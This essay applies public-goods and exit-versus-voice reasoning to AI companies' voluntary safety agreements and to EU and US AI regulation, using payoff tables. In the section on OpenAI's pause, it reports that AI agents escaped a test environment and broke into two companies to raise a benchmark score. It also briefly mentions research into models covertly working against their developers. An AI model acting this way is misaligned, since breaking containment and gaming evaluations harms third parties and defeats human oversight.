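A fixed charge makes solar owners who stay connected pay for the grid however little power they draw. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of 1,000 and ten customers. It can charge each customer 100 for the connection, plus the cost of fuel for each unit used. If three customers install panels but stay connected, they still pay 300 towards the grid, and nobody else's bill rises. However, a poor household that uses only 4 units now pays 100 towards the fixed costs, instead of the 40 it would pay at 10 per unit. Eskom kept fixed charges out of its tariff for small household connections, which reduces this problem but leaves other customers to cover more of the cost.

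The charge also works only while people stay connected. If a solar owner can buy enough batteries to do without the grid for 80 a year, he will disconnect rather than pay a charge of 100, and the others will have to pay his whole share. The grid can collect at most 80 from him. The canal farmers had the same problem with the well owner, who would stay only if they reduced his dues.

A school tax is harder to escape because families owe it whether or not they use the schools, but voters can still change it. The table compares three arrangements in the five-household town as families leave the school, richest first. In the first, everyone must pay a tax of 4. In the second, everyone must pay, and all five households vote on the amount. In the third, only families who use the school pay and vote. When an even number of families vote, the tax is the midpoint between the two middle preferences.

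| Children who have left | Spending per pupil: compulsory tax fixed at 4 | Spending per pupil: compulsory tax, all vote | Spending per pupil: only users pay and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

If the tax is fixed, each departure helps the remaining pupils. If everyone can vote on it, compulsory payment is only slightly better for those pupils than voluntary payment while most families still use the school, and worse once most have left. When only two of the five families remain, they would do better to run their own small school than to let the other three decide the school's budget. The figures exclude fixed costs, and including them would make voluntary payment look worse. The figures are also based on a majority vote in which a minority has no influence.

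Protecting the tax from cuts may therefore matter more than making it compulsory. A town could fix its level for ten years at a time or require a large majority to cut it. But a protected budget also reduces the pressure on a bad school to improve, as Labaree's point about district funding suggests. California's rule instead protected taxpayers, by making it difficult to borrow for schools even where most voters supported the borrowing.

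Governments can also combine taxes with voluntary gifts, as they do for many museums and universities. *Collective Choice and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Epple and Romano, 2003) found that a majority of voters always favours allowing private contributions, even though this may reduce the total raised from taxes and gifts. Presumably some voters choose a lower tax because they expect generous people to make up the difference. A service that relies on such gifts is at risk if its largest donors lose interest.

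Labaree suggests making public schools so good that few families want to leave. This fits de la Croix and Doepke's finding that income hardly affected the choice of school in the states that spent the most. Labaree's approach would give up the transfer that Besley and Coate described, since rich families would use the schools they pay for. But those families would also have a reason to vote for the budget and complain when the teaching got worse.

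An authority can make people keep paying for a service they have left only if they remain within its jurisdiction. A family that switches to a private school still lives in the town and owes its taxes, while one that moves to a richer school district takes its child, vote and local taxes with it.

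## AI companies and voluntary safety agreements

A town can keep taxing a family that has left its public schools, but no one can make a company keep contributing to a voluntary agreement. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that build the most capable AI models have signed several voluntary safety agreements. Some have also published their own safety policies, which they can rewrite.

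The resources these companies share are less visible than a canal. Outside testers who examine one company's model learn how similar models fail. When a company discloses an accident, the others can look for the same fault. If all of them hold back risky models until they understand them better, none falls behind by waiting. They also share the trust of customers and governments, who may not distinguish between AI companies after something goes wrong. Maintaining these resources takes staff time, access to secret models, disclosures that may embarrass the company and, above all, delay. A company that leaves can keep its secrets and sell its next model sooner.

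### Leaving the agreement but not the danger

Suppose five companies each run a 4 percent risk of a serious accident in a year. An accident at any of them costs all five 300 each, because customers turn away from AI in general and legislators punish the whole industry. Thorough outside testing costs a company 10 a year and halves its own risk. If nobody tests, each company expects to lose 60 a year. If all five test, each expects to lose 30 and pays 10 for testing, so it is 20 better off. If one company stops testing while the others continue, it expects to lose 36 and pays nothing for testing. It gains 4, and each of the others loses 6.

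The well owner would have lost nothing if the canal had closed. But this company would lose 60 instead of 36 if the others gave up testing too, so it is a free rider, and the others can pressure it by threatening to stop. Hirschman's high official, who could resign but would still live under the policy he disliked, was in a similar position.

However, a company can buy some safety for itself by hiring testers, guarding its models against theft and monitoring how people use them. Suppose in-house testing costs 2 and lowers the company's risk from 4 to 3 percent. The lower risk saves the company 3, so it buys the testing whatever the others do. Outside testing can then remove only one more percentage point, which is also worth 3 to the company, so the gain from quitting the agreement rises from 4 to 7. The five companies would still do better if they all used outside testing, because each would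 save 15 at a cost of 10.

Like a private substitute, in-house testing therefore weakens a company's interest in the joint safety effort, but it also benefits everyone else. A company that makes its own model safer lowers the risk for all five companies, unlike the household dam in the laboratory game, which protected only one house. In-house testing cannot protect the company from the other four companies' accidents or ensure that others believe its test results.

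That belief matters because the example assumes that the public blames the whole industry. Suppose instead that people can tell who was careless, so an accident costs the company responsible 900 and each of the others 150. The total is the same as before, but halving its own risk now saves a company 18 on average, so it would pay 10 for outside testing even without an agreement. Credible outside evidence can therefore make public trust in each company depend on its own conduct rather than the industry's.

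### Fear of a rival and a good exit option

A company may drop a safety promise because leaving the agreement is profitable, or because it expects a rival to break the promise first. Outsiders see the same broken promise either way. Suppose two companies each choose between delaying a new model for more safety work and racing to release it. The table shows what one of them earns in three situations.

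| The company's situation | Both hold back | It races, rival holds back | It holds back, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears its rival | 100 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Is tempted to cheat | 100 | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| Has an exit option | 100 | 110 | 30 | 110 |

The company in the first row prefers not to race if its rival holds back. It holds back if it is at least 75 percent sure that the rival will too. This level of confidence is harder to reach with more rivals, because all of them must hold back. If each is 90 percent likely to do so, independently of the others, the company can be 81 percent sure that two rivals will both hold back, but only 73 percent sure that three will. Proof of what the rivals are doing can give the company the confidence it needs.

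Proof does not help with the company in the second row, which faces a prisoner's dilemma. It earns most by racing while its rival waits, so only a penalty of more than 20 will stop it. The company in the third row has its own customers, who will pay 110 for the faster model whatever the rival does. It needs a better reason to stay, or a penalty that still applies after it leaves.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the choice AI companies face as a prisoner's dilemma, the second row. The companies' own explanations usually describe the first row, a more flattering account in which they would gladly hold back if the others did. A company that loosened its rules because it feared its rivals can be expected to tighten them again once those rivals have credibly tightened theirs, while one with a good exit option can be expected to loosen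 its rules even when its rivals keep their word.

### Promises up to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including better testing and sharing information about potential harms. For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review asked the companies what they had done since. They were doing more red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and more watermarking of AI-generated content. But the magazine found no meaningful transparency or accountability. Merve Hickok, who directs a research centre on AI policy and reviewed the replies, saw "some good practices towards their own products" but far too little beyond that.

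This is roughly the split the example predicts, with more work on the parts of safety that a company can do for itself. But Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who also reviewed the replies, said it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway. One of the seven, Inflection, whose founder had left for Microsoft, declined to comment.

At a summit at Bletchley, in Britain, four developers agreed to let testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. The three may have been afraid to open their models while rivals kept theirs closed, or they may simply have been reluctant to give access.

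Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the next agreement at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the signers promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risks and not to develop or deploy models that exceeded them.

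The agreements formally commit AI companies to restraint, but each company sets its own threshold. A company can therefore withdraw by rewriting its policy while remaining a signatory, just as a farmer who could decide what counted as a full day's work on the canal would never need to quit. This makes changes to the companies' own policies better evidence of withdrawal than formal departures.

In April 2025, when OpenAI announced a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards during development as well for "Critical" capabilities. Before adjusting these requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the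 risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this clause. If several companies adopted it, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. Suppose two companies have safeguards that would stop 80 percent of attacks, and a third releases a similar model with safeguards that would stop 40 percent. Each of the first two could weaken its safeguards to 45 percent and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met. One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it left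 open how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

As worded, the clause is a response to fear, because it takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous, not when OpenAI finds a better market. A company that only wanted to escape its promises could have dropped them unconditionally, though it would have drawn more criticism.

In the same year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, each of the two rivals also ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both relaxed some safeguards so that the tests would work. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as or better than its own, while two others showed worrying behaviour, especially in helping with misuse. The companies released their newest models only after the tests, so neither had to show its rival anything customers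 could not already use.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, promised more than most. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company said it would pause development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed this pledge when it took effect in February. Anthropic cited a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others with weak protections went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive telling *Time* that it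 made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

Under the new policy, Anthropic's decision to delay depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better precaution at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

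These promises don't cover what may be the most dangerous situation. Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and one of its competitors lacks strong safeguards. One would expect this gap if Anthropic belonged in the first row of the table, since a company that fears its rivals holds back only when it is ahead or sure of them. But Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and a company in the second row could make the same promises and never find the evidence convincing.

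Besides pointing to rivals, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It said it had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons alone and "at reasonable costs", but might be unable to meet the next levels alone, however much it spent. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

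The burden of upkeep is a separate cause from fear and exit. In the stay condition, it can grow until staying is no longer worthwhile, even if the value of leaving remains the same. Proof that rivals were holding back would not have made the missing security technology available, and a penalty for leaving would have punished Anthropic for failing to do something nobody could do. The remedy is to share the burden, for example through joint research or help from governments.

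Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submitting some of these reports to outside reviewers who may criticise it publicly, and setting public safety goals and grading its own progress towards them. It gave up some restraint and offered more disclosure. Disclosure is easier for a company than restraint, but it would also allow rivals to check on one another.

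The episode shows how easily a company can revise a promise to itself. Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting a trust that the company set up to represent the public's long-term interest, and the company must publish what it changed. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions since February. Some of these may have made the policy stricter, but a rival that wanted to rely on it would have to keep checking it for changes.

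### OpenAI's pause and the employees' letter

Shortly before Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the head of Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor. Five months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI did slow down alone. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported.

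This counts against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. Unlike a trawler that can leave a bay after stripping it of fish, OpenAI could not leave behind what its agents had done. But pausing after its own accident may be in a company's own interest. If OpenAI saw a 20 percent chance of another such incident and expected it to cost 900, avoiding it would be worth 180, so a pause that cost 100 would be worthwhile even if no rival paused. A harder test would be whether a company would pause mainly to protect other people, with a rival close behind and no scandal in the news.

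Money may have made the pause easier. Baland and Platteau observed that villagers with a wage can afford to let a forest recover. A company with large reserves can likewise survive a delay that might ruin a start-up with a few months' cash. Wealth improves a company's exit option, but it also makes restraint easier and gives the company more to lose in an accident.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives and that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wrote that every company and every country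 is under pressure not to slow down on its own. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed.

The statement clearly describes fear as the cause, and it proposes a way to coordinate, which suits that cause. But signing committed nobody to slow down, and the signers disagreed about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. OpenAI also gave its support as a company. In a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, it said that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

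Employees can also leave, and those who say why give the company both of Hirschman's signals, exit and voice. Here exit seems to have helped. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower development in an essay entitled "We Must Pace the Frontier". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he did so after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. This timing does not prove that the departures changed his mind, and he had already signed the July statement.

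### Evaluators inside the companies

In the same essay, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch training, talk to staff and follow decisions, whereas an ordinary outside tester sees a finished model for a short time. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also embed evaluators in this way.

An evaluator who works inside two competing companies could assure each that the other is keeping to their safety agreement, without revealing trade secrets. This is the right kind of remedy for a company that fears its rivals, but whether it works depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see and who pays them.

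Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

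OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table follows the account by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
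| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own safety tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The same account calls the choice of assessors good and their work valuable, but says their access is nothing like an employee's. They cannot read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain people, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says it must balance access against security and confidentiality, and Apollo may publish unfavourable findings. These are first pilots, and Transluce expects broader access in 2027. So far, though, OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised, and no rival forced it to fall short. Anthropic had already made the stronger pledge, so fear of being the only company to open up is a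 poor explanation for the shortfall.

An AI company can choose among several evaluators or do without them, while an evaluator who wants to study the most advanced models has only a handful of companies to choose from. This gives the company more bargaining power and, as in the bargaining models, it can get better terms without having to leave. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

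OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers with him, saying the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, Balesni and one of the others believed they were dismissed for their contacts with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, but if Balesni is right, the company has discouraged the employees on whom evaluators most depend from speaking up.

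Evaluators could improve their position by jointly refusing to work below a minimum standard. The open letter is a step toward this, but it would work only if the companies could not hire a consulting firm that had not signed it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check those controls, engage an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg,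 the head of Meta, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

Signing the accord is weak evidence that the richest AI companies, which have the best exit options, were the most willing to commit themselves, because the accord contains no promise to delay a model or stop training. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on the tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the document signalled no government regulation for now. If goodwill and the absence of new laws are worth 15 to a company and the controls add 5 to its spending, it will sign even if it has an excellent exit option and no interest in anyone else's safety.

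Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the White House commitments of 2023. The missing signatures are also hard to interpret, because the two men may have objected to the terms, or nobody may have asked them to sign.

The agreement has since become a little more definite. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met all six companies on 3 December and set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that January date. No signer had left, but none had yet received an unfavourable audit finding.

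The record covers only a few companies over little more than three years. Most explanations come from the companies themselves, and it is easier for a company to blame its rivals than to admit that a promise had become expensive. All the leading companies are also rich, so nobody can compare how rich and poor ones behave under the same agreement, as the experimenters in Leiden could. The best support for fear as a cause is that OpenAI and Anthropic independently made their promises depend on their rivals' conduct, while the best evidence against it is the gap between Altman's pledge and the November agreements. Neither shows that a company left because it had a better alternative.

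### What could hold a stricter agreement together

A stricter agreement would have to reward staying or punish leaving. Each company could pay a deposit and lose it if it raced. In the earlier table, a deposit of more than 20 would stop the tempted company from racing against a patient rival, and one of more than 10 would keep the company with the exit option in the agreement. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, the deposits would have to be as well. A fixed fine that restrained a start-up would hardly deter the richest signers, so deposits should rise with what a company could gain by leaving.

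A deposit also has to be returned if a rival races first. Otherwise, a large enough deposit would force a careful company to keep earning 30 while its careless rival won the market. OpenAI and Anthropic built similar escape clauses into their own policies. But these clauses make an agreement fragile when evidence is poor. Suppose an auditor examines five honest companies a year and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing each one. The chance of at least one false accusation is then 23 percent a year, and any false accusation would release every company from the agreement.

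The evidence is likely to be poor for some time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize from test results beyond the specific settings tested. In Bednar's federation, poor evidence sometimes led members to retaliate by mistake. A milder rule could require a second auditor to confirm an accusation, and could release the others only from the part of the agreement that the offender broke.

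Early detection could partly replace a penalty. Suppose the tempted company starts to race in secret, and its rival responds as soon as it finds out. The company earns at a rate of 120 until then and 60 afterwards. If the rival finds out halfway through, the company earns 90, less than the 100 it would have earned by holding back. Cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for more than two thirds of the period. An embedded evaluator who noticed an undeclared training run within weeks could therefore remove the temptation without fining anyone.

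This assumes that a rival who responds can catch up. "Pacing the Frontier" says that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. If a company's models could then improve their successors faster than a rival could follow, a lead of a few weeks might become permanent, and the company would keep benefiting from having raced even after everyone found out.

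## AI companies and the jurisdictions that regulate them

An AI company can get out of a voluntary agreement by rewriting its own policy, but to get out of a law it has to move beyond the law's reach or persuade legislators to change it. Relocating may not be enough, because some laws apply wherever a company's product is sold or used. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU.

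A rule tied to sales works like a port that checks how every trawler caught its fish, whatever flag it flies.

### What a company can move

People say that a company is "leaving" a jurisdiction when they mean very different things.

| What the company does | What it gives up | Does a rule tied to sales still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters | Staff who will not move | Yes |
| Moves its research or computing | Local researchers, data centres | Yes, for every model it sells there |
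| Withholds a product | Sales of that product | Not to that product |
| Refuses a voluntary code | An easier way to show that it obeys the law | Yes |
| Threatens any of these | Some goodwill | Yes |

A company can avoid a rule tied to where models are built by moving its research or computing. If one state restricted how companies train models there, a company could train its models in another state and still sell them in the first. Regulators who worry about this have good reason to tie their rules to sales instead.

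A threat to relocate can still frighten legislators, because a state can lose tax revenue even if it keeps its power to regulate the company. Suppose a state collects $200 million a year in taxes from a company's staff. Moving would cost the company $500 million and would not free it from the state's safety rules, which apply to anyone who sells there. So the company has no reason to leave because of those rules, but a governor who is unsure of this might weaken them to protect the $200 million.

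### When leaving a market pays

Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and makes a profit of €1.8 billion a year in the EU. Complying with the AI Act would cost it €0.2 billion, so it keeps €1.6 billion if it complies and nothing if it leaves. It could also stay and ignore the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Here 3 percent is €1.2 billion. If *p* is the chance of the full fine, ignoring the rules brings in 1.8 − 1.2*p* billion euros on average, which is more than complying does only if *p* is below one in six.

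The table shows how much the company keeps, in billions of euros, compared with a company that has the same turnover but hardly any European business.

| Choice | EU profit of 1.8 | EU profit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1.6 | −0.05 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Defy, with a one in ten chance of the full fine | 1.68 | 0.03 |
| Defy, with a one in five chance | 1.56 | −0.09 |

The company with little European business is better off leaving than complying, but it would rather stay and break the rules if the chance of the full fine is below one in eight.

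The two companies are equally rich, so sales in a market are what tie a company to it. Extra wealth from elsewhere makes defiance less attractive. If the first company's turnover doubled to €80 billion while its European profit stayed the same, the maximum fine would also double, and defiance would be profitable only if the chance of being fined were below one in twelve. Leaving would still earn it nothing. A rich company can survive the loss of Europe more easily than a poor one, but that doesn't give it a reason to accept the loss.

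The first company might have a reason to leave if its departure deterred other governments that were about to pass similar laws. Leaving costs it €1.6 billion a year. If each of those laws would cost it another €0.2 billion, its departure would have to deter more than eight governments to be worthwhile. Only a rich company could afford to do this, and its rivals would gain its European customers.

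Withholding a single product is more plausible. Suppose the company's chatbot brings in €1.75 billion of its European profit and costs €0.12 billion to bring into line with the rules, while its image generator brings in the other €0.05 billion and costs €0.08 billion. The company earns €1.6 billion if it sells both and €1.63 billion if it sells only the chatbot. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company withheld the image generator because compliance cost too much, because the product was not ready, or because it wanted to turn European customers against the law. Legislators can expect the company to blame the law in all three cases.

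### OpenAI's threat in 2023

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). The draft might have classed large models such as GPT-4 as "high risk" and subjected them to additional safety requirements. Altman cited technical limits, so he was claiming that OpenAI might be unable to comply however much it spent, rather than that the European market was too small to justify the effort.

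Two days later he wrote that OpenAI was excited to operate in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) also quotes Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, as replying that Europe's rules "cannot be bargained". The Decoder (2023) thought the threat had never been serious, since OpenAI would not have left a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. In the bargaining models, too, a threat to leave for good has little effect if the party making it would do better by staying.

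The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June, three weeks after the threat, and OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It gave the developers of powerful models a smaller set of duties, such as assessing risks and preventing illegal content.

But OpenAI had been asking for these changes for a year. Documents released by the Commission show that three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022 and that the company sent them a seven-page paper that September (Perrigo 2023). In the paper, OpenAI opposed an amendment that might have made ChatGPT high-risk, and Parliament left the amendment out. OpenAI also argued that an AI system that only drafts job descriptions or exam questions should not count as high-risk, and lawmakers later added a similar exemption. Microsoft and Google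 had also lobbied for looser rules, so the changes may not have been due to OpenAI alone.

The timing also makes it less likely that the threat was the cause. Lawmakers had already broadly agreed on a draft earlier in May, and Altman told Reuters he had heard that the rules would get "pulled back". The 2023 record therefore looks like a success for voice. Officials first met with OpenAI months before it released ChatGPT, when few Europeans would have missed the company. This weakens the objection that officials listened to OpenAI's paper because they knew it could keep its products out of Europe, and that the company, like the Wallenbergs in Sweden, didn't need to make a threat.

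### Refusing the code of practice

The final Act left open how developers of general-purpose models should prove that they follow it. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice to address this, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few companies that build the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

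Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, and a year later it had still not signed. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan also said that the code went far beyond the AI Act and warned that this overreach would throttle the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe.

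Meta was still bound by the law after it declined to sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance by other means and can expect more inspections. Signing makes compliance cheaper and more predictable, because the Commission then mainly checks whether the company keeps to the code. Meta gave up that convenience and kept its European customers. Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that Meta has since signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, so it apparently objected to particular terms and not to European codes in general.

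Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. If companies mainly wanted to avoid the work of making advanced models safe, xAI would probably have refused the safety chapter first. It may have had more to fear from disclosing its training data, or the safety chapter may have required little that it wasn't already doing.

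*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed the whole code and, in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, set out how its safety and transparency work matched the code's requirements. By then the law was narrower than the draft Altman had criticised, so his change of tone does not show that he was bluffing about the original.

### Enforcement since August 2026

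Until August 2026, a company that ignored the duties on general-purpose models risked little, because the European Commission could not fine it. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Europe can now threaten to remove OpenAI's models from its market, the same exit that Altman once threatened. This power makes defiance less attractive. Suppose the company with €1.8 billion of European profit would, if punished, lose all of that profit and pay the full fine. Its expected profit from defiance would then be 1.8 − 3*p* billion euros, where *p* is the chance of punishment, and defiance would pay only if *p* was below one in fifteen.

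It is unclear how likely companies are to be caught breaking the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is few compared with the companies' workforces, but the strictest rules apply to only a handful of developers. Some failures also become public without an inspection. For example, the Commission did not need to test OpenAI's models to learn that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

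The Commission issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, within four weeks of gaining its new powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Commission. The duty to publish these summaries had applied before the Commission could enforce it.

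In September a European Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent accidents, including their number, their effects on the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also describes an open letter in which researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own accounts of themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those accounts.

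The Commission is thus still asking questions, and no large company has yet had to choose between a heavy fine under the AI Act and leaving the EU. The nearest comparison is the €890 million fine that the Commission imposed on Google in July 2026 for breaching another EU law, the Digital Markets Act. In September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. It complied and stayed, as the calculation predicts for a company with large European sales, though an established search business is harder to give up than a new AI product.

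The American government also responded to the fine. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If such warnings made the Commission reluctant to punish American AI companies, the chance of a full fine could fall below one in six, or even one in fifteen. With its government's support, a company that could not afford to leave the EU market could then risk breaking the law there.

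### American states and the push to override them

In the United States, states have passed most of the AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the safety of the most advanced models, and California also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A company that left California for Texas to avoid regulation would still face some. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) notes that Texas has banned the development of AI that encourages people to kill themselves, harm others or commit crimes.

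A company can ask the federal government to override strict state rules instead of moving to a state with weaker ones. An override frees it from those rules, and it keeps all its customers and employees. Policy analysts said in May 2026 that large technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for one national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The firms argue that a patchwork of state laws slows innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

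Every attempt to pass such an override in Congress has failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, in that year's defence bill, also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered too burdensome.

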